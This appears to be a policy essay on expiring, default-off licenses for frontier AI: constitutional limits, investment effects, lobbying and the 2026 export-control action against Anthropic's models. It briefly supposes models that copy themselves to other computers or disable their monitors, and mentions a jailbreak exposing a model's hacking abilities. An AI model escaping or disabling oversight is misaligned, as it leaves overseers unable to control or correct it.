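- A bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, whereas the harm from an AI model may spread to people who never used it.
- One company usually answers for a drug, while different companies may train, modify, host and sell an AI model.

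Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval regulation could work for AI. They want governments to learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve testing methods, which could overcome some of these problems. *Certified Safe* is more optimistic, but it also lists the need for reliable experiments among the major obstacles. Better tests would also help with stalls, since commissioners who trust the results have less to argue about.

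U.S. drug law also treats research less strictly than sale. A company that wants to test a new drug on people files an application and may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects, but it cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it. A license to train an AI model would apply the stricter rule, approval in advance, at the research stage.

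## Legal certainty and constitutional limits in the United States

Unlike a drug company, an AI developer stuck in a slow license review might be able to claim that its language model is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. If training or releasing a model counts as speech, a license requirement may be a prior restraint, which blocks speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterward. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. They accept some licensing systems, but only with safeguards that leave the licensing authority little room to let an application go unanswered.

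### Why a censor has to answer

Ronald Freedman showed a film called *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theater without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state conceded that the board would have licensed the film, but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the conviction because the board had no deadline for its decisions and a film it rejected could not be shown during an appeal. In the one reported case that showed how long appeals took, the first court ruling took four months and the final one six.

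The Court required three safeguards. The censor must, "within a specified brief period", either issue a license or go to court. It must also carry the burden of proving that the Constitution doesn't protect the film. The courts must reach a final decision promptly.

These rules still allow a default-off system for a short time, since a film can't be shown while the censor decides, but they don't allow the censor to delay indefinitely. If a training run counted as speech and the four-member commission split two to two, the laboratory's license could not stay lapsed until a member changed their mind. The commission would have to go to court, but if it lacked the three votes for a decision, it would probably lack them for a lawsuit too. A statute could solve this by requiring the commission's lawyers to file suit automatically when the deadline passes, so that a judge would decide.

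The burden of proof is a further difficulty, because *Freedman* puts it on the government, whereas most licensing proposals would require developers to show that their models are safe.

*FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990) loosened these requirements for some licenses. Dallas required sexually oriented businesses to get a license from the police chief, who had 30 days to approve it, but health, fire and building inspectors had to sign off first and had no deadline. Six justices found this unconstitutional. Three of them, led by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, required only a deadline for the decision and prompt court review. They did not make the city start the lawsuit or carry the burden of proof, because a business that needs a license to operate has a strong reason to sue, while a theater may not sue over one film. A frontier developer has far more at stake than either. In 2004 the Court added that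 courts must rule promptly as well as start their review promptly, though ordinary court procedures are usually fast enough.

### The park-permit reply

Supporters of AI licensing can answer with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). Chicago required a permit for any park event with more than fifty people, and campaigners for legal marijuana sued after the city refused some of their rallies. They argued that the city had to meet the *Freedman* requirements. The Court unanimously disagreed because the permit rule was content-neutral, meaning it did not depend on what anyone wanted to say and applied to soccer players and picnickers as well.

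A license for any training run above 10^26 operations looks similar, because the number of operations, like the number of people in a park, has nothing to do with the message. But the Court also considered the grounds for refusing a permit, and none of Chicago's thirteen concerned the content of speech. An authority that refused a license because a model could explain how to make a pathogen would be judging content, at least in part. The analogy is also weaker because Chicago was allocating space in its own parks, whereas a laboratory trains models on its own or rented computers.

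Even a content-neutral permit system needs adequate standards and effective court review. Chicago's officials had 14 days to decide, extendable to 28, and had to explain a refusal in writing. An AI law modeled on Chicago's system would still need published grounds for refusal and a way to challenge refusals, and a deadline for decisions would make both easier to defend.

The deadline can be longer than Chicago's. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and the Court in *Freedman* recognized that suitable time limits vary by industry. The Court suggested letting exhibitors submit films early enough to get a final decision before opening night. An AI authority could likewise require renewal applications several months before expiry, so that a refusal, and perhaps the first court ruling on it, would come before the old license expired.

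### Whether a model is speech

The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written, but officials told him he needed an export license. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him, two to one, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. The court reasoned that cryptographers exchange ideas in source code, the text that programmers write, so the licensing rules were a prior restraint. The rules gave officials 90 days to decide on an application, but officials could easily avoid that deadline by referring the application to the president, who had no time limit.

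The ruling has little legal force today. Later in 1999 the appeals court withdrew it and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before that panel ruled, and the case went back to the trial court. A judge dismissed it in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein.

Other courts have since accepted that code can be expressive but have usually let the government regulate what it does. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes the case of an engineer charged with illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactors. The engineer argued that code is speech, but the judge let the indictment stand.

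Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not the model's weights. They reason that engineers write the algorithms and discuss them with one another, while the weights are a trillion numbers that nobody discusses individually and that instruct a machine instead of informing a person. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, reach the same conclusion and treat sharing weights as conduct. Mark and Scher describe the revised version of their analysis, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, as a starting point for future work, so their predictions deserve some caution.

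Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues the opposite. A digital image is also a list of numbers that nobody can read without software, yet it is plainly speech. Developers shape a model's point of view by choosing what it learns from. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for example, would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. Paradis would therefore apply strict scrutiny, under which a law must be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling government interest. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, adds that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that a developer's choices of training data and guardrails resemble an editor's.

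Paradis' example shows why a government should not be able to refuse a license over a model's politics. The example is less relevant when the government refuses a license because the model copies itself to other computers or disables its monitors, since neither behavior expresses a point of view.

Courts have so far said little about models themselves. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at that early stage to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as speech, but let the company argue that its users had a right to receive that output. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a California law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its First Amendment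 claim. xAI appealed.

Neither case involved a license. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, calls First Amendment questions the most important legal questions in AI and expects courts to settle them. Until they do, legislators have to write a law that could survive whichever way the courts rule.

### Training, internal use and publication

A developer's free-speech claim against licensing is strongest when the license covers public release. A public release gives millions of people text to read, so the developer can invoke readers' rights as well as its own. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a license for public access as an administrative prior restraint, which is lawful if it comes with clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a burden on the government to justify refusal. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a public release would be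 blocked if the government did not respond, so the bill would need a deadline for decisions to meet that test.

For training, the developer has to rely more on its choice of data, because no outsider has read anything yet. A threshold based on computation helps the government here, as long as the license doesn't depend on which books or websites the developer uses. The authority's tests raise a harder question. Mark and Scher think a court might apply strict scrutiny to tests for dangerous text, but that the government could still win. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government ban even teaching designated terrorist groups to resolve conflicts peacefully, without proof that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. They think that help with biological weapons fits this precedent well, but that some judges may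 find the risk of losing control of an AI system too abstract.

Internal use has the weakest claim to First Amendment protection. An AI agent that tests code overnight for its own developer has no audience, and a limit on how many such agents may run does not restrict what researchers may tell one another. The law would be much more vulnerable to challenge if it also stopped researchers from publishing their methods. To block publication, the government must show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm, a test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

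If courts accept these distinctions, the rules that would stop dangerous work earliest are also the easiest to defend. The law could then let a regulator go longer without deciding on a training license than on a release license. But nobody knows whether courts will accept them, and a law that let a deadlock block training indefinitely would fail if a court sided with Paradis. Setting a deadline for decisions on all three kinds of license has little downside by comparison, provided that a missed deadline leads to a court hearing and not to automatic approval.

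### Refusing a renewal

Even if the courts decide that models are not speech, the Fifth Amendment still bars the federal government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. A license can count as property for this purpose.

An expiry date weakens a developer's legal claim to keep its license. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a Wisconsin university had declined to renew a professor's one-year contract without giving reasons. The Supreme Court held that the professor had no right to a hearing, because the job ended with the contract and nothing had promised another year. Mark and Scher recommend expiring licenses partly because an indefinite license would create an indefinite entitlement.

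How well an expiring license protects the government from lawsuits depends on how the statute words renewal. If the authority *may* renew, the developer can hope for renewal but has no right to it. If the authority *must* renew once a model passes certain tests, a developer whose model passes can claim that it is entitled to the license. Clear renewal standards therefore help developers plan but also give them more grounds to sue.

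Ending a license mid-term requires more procedure. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia had suspended the licenses of uninsured drivers after accidents without considering whether they might have been at fault. The Supreme Court required a hearing on that question before suspension. To decide what procedure is required, courts weigh the private interest, the risk of a mistake and the burden of extra procedure on the government. In an emergency the hearing can come afterward, as the Court held in 1908 when Chicago officials wanted to destroy food they considered unfit to eat. The government could probably also suspend a model's license before a hearing if the model posed an imminent danger.

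If commissioners split two to two on renewing a license, it lapses without any stated reasons. The developer doesn't know what to fix, and a judge has no explanation to review. Congress addressed this problem at FERC in 2018 by requiring every commissioner to write a statement of their views when a split vote or a missing quorum lets an electricity rate take effect. An AI statute could require the same when a license lapses, so that the developer could address the opposing commissioners' concerns in its next application.

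### Claims for compensation

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Mark and Scher note that a developer might claim compensation for money it spent on a model it cannot release, though they do not analyze the question. The claim would be hard to win if the government regulated the model without seizing it. Courts look at the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action.

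Two Supreme Court cases suggest how courts might treat claims for compensation. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment. A temporary stop in training would probably get similar treatment. In an earlier case, Monsanto sought compensation for the government's use and disclosure of its pesticide research. The Court accepted in 1984 that trade secrets are property, but tied Monsanto's rights to the protections the law provided when the company submitted each set of data.

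By that reasoning, a developer that starts a billion-dollar training run under a license it knows will expire has a weak claim if the authority later refuses renewal. A developer that started before Congress passed the law has a stronger claim, and a developer that must delete its weights or hand them to the government has a stronger claim still. Congress could reduce the risk by announcing the rules well before they took effect and including a transition period for runs already under way. A developer that won its claim would normally receive money from the government but not permission to resume training.

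### Suits over delay

A developer waiting for a licensing decision might sue to get one. The Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to conclude matters within a reasonable time, and courts can compel a decision that an agency has "unreasonably delayed", though they generally can't order the agency to grant the license.

A lawsuit over agency delay is a poor substitute for a deadline. Since a 1984 case against the Federal Communications Commission, courts have weighed six factors, including whether Congress set a timetable and whether a faster decision would draw resources from more important work. Courts also tolerate delay more readily when it threatens profits rather than health, and a laboratory waiting for a training license would mostly be complaining about lost profits. A judge might also hesitate to move one developer ahead of others in the queue. The litigation could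 take several times as long as a 30-day license lasts.

A developer challenging a delay has a much better case if the statute sets a timetable. Congress could also treat silence at the deadline as a refusal, as the AI Kill Switch Act does with companies' petitions, so that the developer has a decision to appeal. The rule would remain default-off because the work stays stopped in the meantime.

### Licensing without a licensing law in 2026

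The events of June and July 2026 show what developers face when the government controls releases without any of these protections. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for the order's clause disclaiming mandatory licensing. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, secured the 30-day limit and kept the framework voluntary.

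The disclaimer applied only to "this section" of the White House order, and another section left agencies' existing legal powers intact. The order also gave no one a right to sue, so a developer that submitted a model and received no response could not enforce it in court.

Within ten days the administration used one of those existing powers. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Amazon had warned officials of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that could expose the hacking abilities of Claude Fable 5. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause its latest releases. On June 12, Anthropic received an export-control letter and had 90 minutes to comply. The letter barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models, and it led the company to withdraw both Fable 5 and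 Mythos 5.

The legal basis was plausible but untested. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the Commerce Department most likely relied on its power to tell a company by private letter that it needs an export license, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department had used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but never so broadly. Export law applies most clearly to model weights, but the weights never left Anthropic's servers when customers used Fable. Whether using a model from abroad counts as an export is unclear enough that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

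The two sides also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said it could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said it had exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. No court tested either account. If the department did use the Export Control Reform Act, Anthropic could not have brought an ordinary suit over the department's failure to give reasons, because that law exempts export decisions from the usual rules on judicial review. Anthropic could still have brought a constitutional challenge.

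On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). Anthropic's models became available again at about the same time. The government had lifted the export controls by July 2, though Fortune (2026) still described the result as "essentially a licensing regime". The Center for American Progress cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

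In less than six weeks, the practical default for the most powerful models had changed without a new law. Anthropic had kept Fable on the market until the government acted, whereas OpenAI waited for the government to agree before its broad launch. The wait lasted only twelve days, but OpenAI had no published deadline and nowhere to appeal a refusal.

### Critics who disagree about licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but objects that one president can do so in secret and without clear authority from Congress. It imagines an administration giving one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refusing the other party's. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

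Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, dislikes pre-approval in any form and expects it to become politicized. But Londoño thinks the informal system is worse than an "FDA for AI", because a formal regulator would at least have to publish standards, give reasons and allow appeals. Nobody outside the process knows what made Fable too dangerous to offer or what made it safe enough to bring back. (Anthropic restored it with stricter safeguards.)

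Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in a June 17 *Guardian* column that frontier AI should be licensed before deployment, with minimum safety standards and outside checks, according to a summary by AInauten. TechDefused reported that Russell thought the action against Fable and Mythos strengthened the case for licensing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

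These writers want different amounts of regulation, so their common complaint about the June order carries some weight. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* makes the complaint most concretely, arguing that the Commerce Department should publish its criteria for restricting a model already in use and that Congress should then write them into law. That would improve any licensing system, but it does not settle whether permission should lapse or continue by default. An emergency power with good standards and quick appeals would also answer most of the criticism.

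The administration reportedly finished its secret framework in early August. Congress has passed none of the pending bills since then, so developers still have no statutory deadline, standard or right of appeal for these reviews.

### Whether an expiry date makes the law more predictable

An expiring license would have given Anthropic advance notice of the date its permission might end, which it lacked in June 2026. The company could then have prepared its customers, kept an older model ready and asked a court for a quick ruling before access ended. It could do none of this in ninety minutes. But a developer also needs renewal standards that the authority applies consistently, so that it can predict whether its permission will actually end on the published date.

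The license also has to replace surprise orders to some extent. If Congress created annual licenses but left the export-control power as it is, a developer would risk losing permission at each renewal and still risk a surprise order at any time. A licensing law could reduce this problem by making its own procedure the only one officials may use, except for a short emergency suspension. The FRONTIER Act makes its procedure exclusive for imminent catastrophic risk.

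Short terms take away much of the certainty. If the government could halt a four-month training run at any time, and the chance of an order were 2% a month, the run would have a 92% chance of finishing. If the government could stop it only by refusing to renew a 30-day license, a run that started on the first day of a license would need three renewals. With a 2% chance of each renewal failing, the run would have a 94% chance of finishing, which is hardly any better. If deadlocks and funding gaps raised the chance of a failed renewal to 10%, the run's chance of finishing would drop to 73%.

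An annual license granted on the day the run began would remove the renewal risk, as would a license covering one approved run from start to finish. But either would let a danger discovered in the first week continue for nearly four months, unless someone with emergency power stopped the run.

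## Investment, competition and industry opposition

A training run lasts a few months, but the computing cluster it runs on takes years to pay for. Investors therefore must consider many renewals at once. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any company's accounts.

### What a lapse costs

Suppose a developer spends $50 billion on a cluster and writes it off evenly over five years. The cluster loses about $27 million in value every day, whether or not it is used. A lapse that idled all of it for 30 days would waste roughly $820 million, before counting interest, wages and lost customers. That is less than 2% of the purchase price, so one short lapse would hurt the developer without ruining it. Idling the cluster for a year would waste $10 billion.

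Investors will also ask how likely a lapse is. With annual licenses, running a cluster for five years takes four renewals after the first license. If each renewal has a 95% chance of success, the cluster has about an 81% chance of running without interruption (0.95^4). Monthly licenses would take 59 renewals, and each would need about a 99.65% chance of success to match that 81%. If each had a 95% chance, the chance of five uninterrupted years would be about 5%.

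Short license terms stop dangerous work sooner, but investors will accept them only if renewal is almost automatic. With a 99.65% renewal rate, an authority that licensed five developers monthly would refuse about one renewal every five years, so it would be hard to tell whether it was still reviewing applications.

How serious this conflict is depends on why renewals fail. Suppose a danger serious enough to end a license has a 5% chance of appearing each year. Monthly reviews don't make such dangers more common, so an authority that refused renewals only for that reason would still grant about 99.6% of monthly renewals. But more votes do mean more accidental lapses, because an empty seat, a backlog or an unrelated quarrel can block any of them. If each vote has a 1% chance of failing by accident, the chance of at least one accidental lapse in five years is about 4% with annual licenses and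 45% with monthly ones. An authority that wants short terms therefore has to prevent accidental lapses, which is easier to defend than approving nearly every renewal.

### Why investors might wait

In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain why uncertainty can hold back a project that looks profitable. If investors can't recover their money once they spend it but can postpone the decision, waiting is valuable because bad news may arrive before they commit. Investing now gives up that option, so the expected profit has to exceed the value of waiting, not just zero.

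Suppose the $50 billion cluster would earn $70 billion in today's money if the developer kept its license throughout, but only $20 billion if the authority refused to renew it a year from now. If the chance of refusal is 20%, building now has expected earnings of $60 billion and an expected profit of $10 billion. But the developer could wait for the authority's decision and build only if it got the renewal. It would have an 80% chance of a $20 billion profit and would otherwise lose nothing. Discounted by 10% for the year's delay, that is worth about $14.5 billion, so waiting is better.

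Competition can reverse this result. If rivals won customers during the year and reduced the cluster's earnings from $70 billion to $60 billion, waiting would be worth only about $7.3 billion and the developer would build immediately. AI companies probably feel this pressure more than most other companies.

Waiting to invest also helps only if it resolves the uncertainty, and a developer whose license is renewed for one year faces the same uncertainty the next. Investors may therefore demand a higher return instead of waiting. An investor who wants an average of 10% a year and sees a 5% yearly chance of losing everything needs about 16% in the years when the license is renewed. Investors would rarely lose everything after a refusal, since the owner could rent out the cluster or sell the chips. But Dixit and Pindyck point out that specialized equipment is hard to sell when the whole industry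 is in trouble, and a danger that closed one laboratory might also close the most likely buyers of its equipment.

They also argue that stable and credible policy may encourage investment more than low taxes or low interest rates do. A strict license with predictable renewals could therefore deter less investment than a lenient one that officials keep threatening to change.

### Objections to a pause and to kill switches

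The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objected to the Sanders-Casar bill as soon as the sponsors announced it. In a statement, its president, Daniel Castro, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He argued that stronger AI could speed up medical research and lower families' costs, while many of the worst risks "remain speculative". He wants safety testing to continue alongside development. Some of these objections apply only to the bill's permanent ban on superintelligence, but even a temporary halt would delay the benefits he describes.

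The sponsors reply that AI companies have already lost control of some systems and have promised to stop in such circumstances. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites Meta's statement that it would "stop development" and OpenAI's that it would "halt further development" if their technology became too dangerous to operate safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its training in August, so the office's claim that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to back up these commitments is too strong.

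Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposes enforcement through hardware. Its August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia points out that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar also use its chips, and argues that any built-in off-switch would create a single point of failure for hackers to attack. Its main precedent is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device that gave the US government a way to read protected messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government abandoned the program.

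Only some of these objections apply to chips that need a fresh license. Nvidia objects to controls that can disable a chip remotely without the owner's knowledge. An owner would know about the license when buying the chip, and the chip would stop working when the license expired, without anyone sending an "off" signal. A law could also cover only the most powerful data-center chips and exempt hospital scanners. The objection about a single point of failure still applies, because someone could steal the authority's signing key or disable the service that issues licenses.

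### The Chip Security Act

Much of the chip industry has also fought a far milder measure. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad, to catch smuggling to China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* explains that a chip could show its location to within about 50 miles by answering a signal, because the signal's travel time reveals the distance. Owners of disconnected data centers could rely on inspections instead. The bill also bars any interpretation that would require a kill switch.

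Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, had planned something closer to a default-off rule. Reuters reported that he wanted regulators to track chips and to prevent them from booting up without a proper export license. The bill dropped the boot restriction. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft also postpones more invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down, until after a feasibility study.

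Even so, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster disputes this, saying Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100 chips, so the claim that tracking is infeasible looks weak.

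The association's other concern, that foreign customers might stop trusting American chips, is harder to test. According to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, six companies disagreed, telling congressional leaders that they expect verification to bring faster export approvals and larger sales.

Opposition has weakened as evidence of smuggling has grown. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia's monitoring software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Three days later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The same day, the committee's chairman,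 Tim Scott, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, though Congress still has to pass the package.

Supporters needed about nineteen months and a smuggling scandal to bring this bill close to passage, even though a chip that failed its location check would keep running. A bill for chips that shut down without a license would face the same objections and a stronger one, because a failed license check would stop the chip from working.

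### Political spending in 2026

According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. The $50 billion cluster in the example loses that much value in a week. If investors thought a licensing bill threatened even one such cluster, they could easily justify spending several times as much to defeat it.

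AI companies and investors have funded both opponents and supporters of stronger AI rules. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that want to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promote them. The largest such network is Leading the Future. Public First, a network partly funded by Anthropic, supports candidates who favor stronger rules.

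The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to election records that Matt Sledge analyzed in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) and Bot Mutiny summarized in *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of that for or against one congressional candidate, Alex Bores of New York, who had written a state AI law that mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans. Bores lost in June. Expiring licenses could cost developers far more than that law, so a sponsor should expect at least as much attention from these networks.

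Money seems to have helped less once voters were paying attention. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, although it reported $34 million in cash. Sledge connects the change of tactics to a backlash against AI in both parties, and Bores said the spending against him had drawn more attention to the issue.

### Support from laboratories and the public

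Altman has changed his position on licensing more than once. In May 2023 he asked senators for a licensing agency, but two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. By September 2026, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk were at odds with President Trump over his resistance to more oversight, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

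Common Dreams reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed the idea of a government mechanism to slow the industry. Such a mechanism could be default-on, leaving permission in place unless the government acts, so a company could sincerely support it and still oppose a license that expires on a fixed date.

Some employees go further than their employers. Fortune names two who endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks that superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said, as a personal view, that on the present path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Their endorsements show that some people inside the laboratories are worried, but not how many. The more than 1,300 employees who signed the July appeal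 asked for a weaker measure, which was to give government the ability to pace automated AI research.

Polls suggest that voters would accept some delay. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The Future of Life Institute asked a question closer to a default-off rule the same year, and 64% of respondents said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it was shown to be safe and controllable, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for such restrictions, so its result calls for some caution. Neither survey included a question about losing a service people already use because a commission had split two to two.

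### Relocation and foreign rivals

A developer that disliked American licensing could not easily move a $50 billion cluster, but it could build the next one abroad, and its researchers could use it without leaving California. Faisal reports that Chinese companies already use advanced chips remotely in other countries' data centers, and Congress is trying to restrict this. A license for a particular building would therefore be easy to avoid.

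The usual reply is to license the developer instead, so that the rule covers any training it directs, wherever the chips are. The government could also refuse to export chips to countries without similar rules. Both measures would work fairly well against an established American company, but less well against a new company with foreign staff and customers, particularly if it could buy smuggled chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024.

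ITIF argues that even if no one relocates, a ban would give China a strategic advantage and leave the risks in place, because China will not stop just because the United States does. How much this matters for an expiring license depends on how long a lapse lasts. If American laboratories were six months ahead, a needless one-month halt would erase a sixth of their lead, and a year-long halt would put them behind.

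How much falling behind matters also depends on the danger. It makes things worse if the worry is that a hostile government will use powerful AI against the United States. But if the worry is a model that nobody can control, reaching it first is no advantage, and stopping one laboratory removes one possible source of the disaster and may give everyone more time to find a solution. The Sanders-Casar bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls in the meantime. No such agreement exists yet, so for now a halt would prevent only part of the harm, and the danger must be more probable for a default stop to be worthwhile.

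### Whether licenses protect large companies

Economists have long suspected that established companies welcome licensing because it keeps out competitors. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. If reviews cost each developer $50 million a year, that would be 0.5% of the yearly depreciation on a $50 billion cluster, but 10% of the budget of a challenger that spends $500 million. A stalled renewal is also more dangerous for the challenger, because a young company might run out of cash, while Google could rely on advertising revenue for a year.

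Supporters of licensing answer that a compute threshold exempts small developers. This helps competition but leaves a safety gap, because cheap models can be powerful. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock note that California's vetoed 2024 bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind a leading reasoning system. Lowering the threshold would cover such models but also require more small companies to get a license.

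A freeze could favor the market leader even without fees, since the leader would keep selling the best model while nobody was allowed to overtake it. The authority could let competitors catch up by capping capability at the level of the best approved model, though more companies would then be working close to dangerous capability levels.

If licensing mainly protected large companies, they would probably ask for it consistently. Altman's reversals and OpenAI investors' spending against much weaker rules suggest that these companies don't see licensing as clearly benefiting them. But companies that oppose a licensing law could still shape it after it passes.

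### The case for keeping the default on

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose the strongest alternative to a default-off rule. They agree with supporters of licensing that AI might transform society within ten years, that nobody knows which dangers it will bring, and that governments will eventually have to supervise it. But they conclude that governments should avoid strict rules for now and prepare to act competently later. They call the approach radical because they would spend almost unlimited public money on preparation. They think a measure would be worth its cost even if it had a 95% chance of being useless.

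They want developers to report test results and security measures to the government, and outside auditors to check the reports. Employees who reveal serious dangers would get legal protection. The government would pay enough to hire leading researchers, keep a reserve of private experts for emergencies and expand the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its AI testing office. They consider the burden on companies negligible. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months.

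Winter and Bullock reject licenses that allow only systems already proven safe. They argue that regulation can do more harm than the danger it addresses, and that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They think governments are bad at predicting technology and slow to correct their mistakes. For example, the personal computer soon made a 1992 law on home audio recording mostly obsolete. They also consider their own proposals much more likely to pass, and the fate of the moratorium bills so far supports that judgment.

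Preparation would shorten deliberation delays caused by a lack of information. In the example of the half-trained model, two commissioners doubted the laboratory's tests and wanted better ones. A well-staffed testing office might produce those in a few weeks and end the deadlock, whereas an expiring license would stop the work without showing whether the model was dangerous. But good tests wouldn't resolve delays caused by a vacant commission seat or a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable.

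The plan is also less definite about who would order a stop. Winter and Bullock want agencies to have flexible powers, but they left out a major expansion of emergency powers because a government could use them against its critics. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials were punishing the company for taking a lawful position in contract talks. If agencies lacked the necessary power when a danger appeared, Congress would have to grant it. Winter and Bullock stress how hard that is, noting that only 27 bills became law in 2023.

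Their concern about abuse is also a serious objection to expiring licenses. Under a default-on rule, an administration that wants to hurt a company has to issue an order, which the company can challenge. Under an expiring license, it could get the same result by doing nothing, for instance by leaving commission seats empty until the license ran out.

One of their proposals, if-then rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, could connect the two approaches. Congress could pass a licensing law now that would take effect only when, say, AI systems could carry out most AI research without human help. Developers would keep today's freedom until then, and Congress would not have to act again in a crisis. However, someone would have to decide whether the event had occurred, and the commission could deadlock over that instead unless the trigger was easy to measure.

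### Concessions and what they give up

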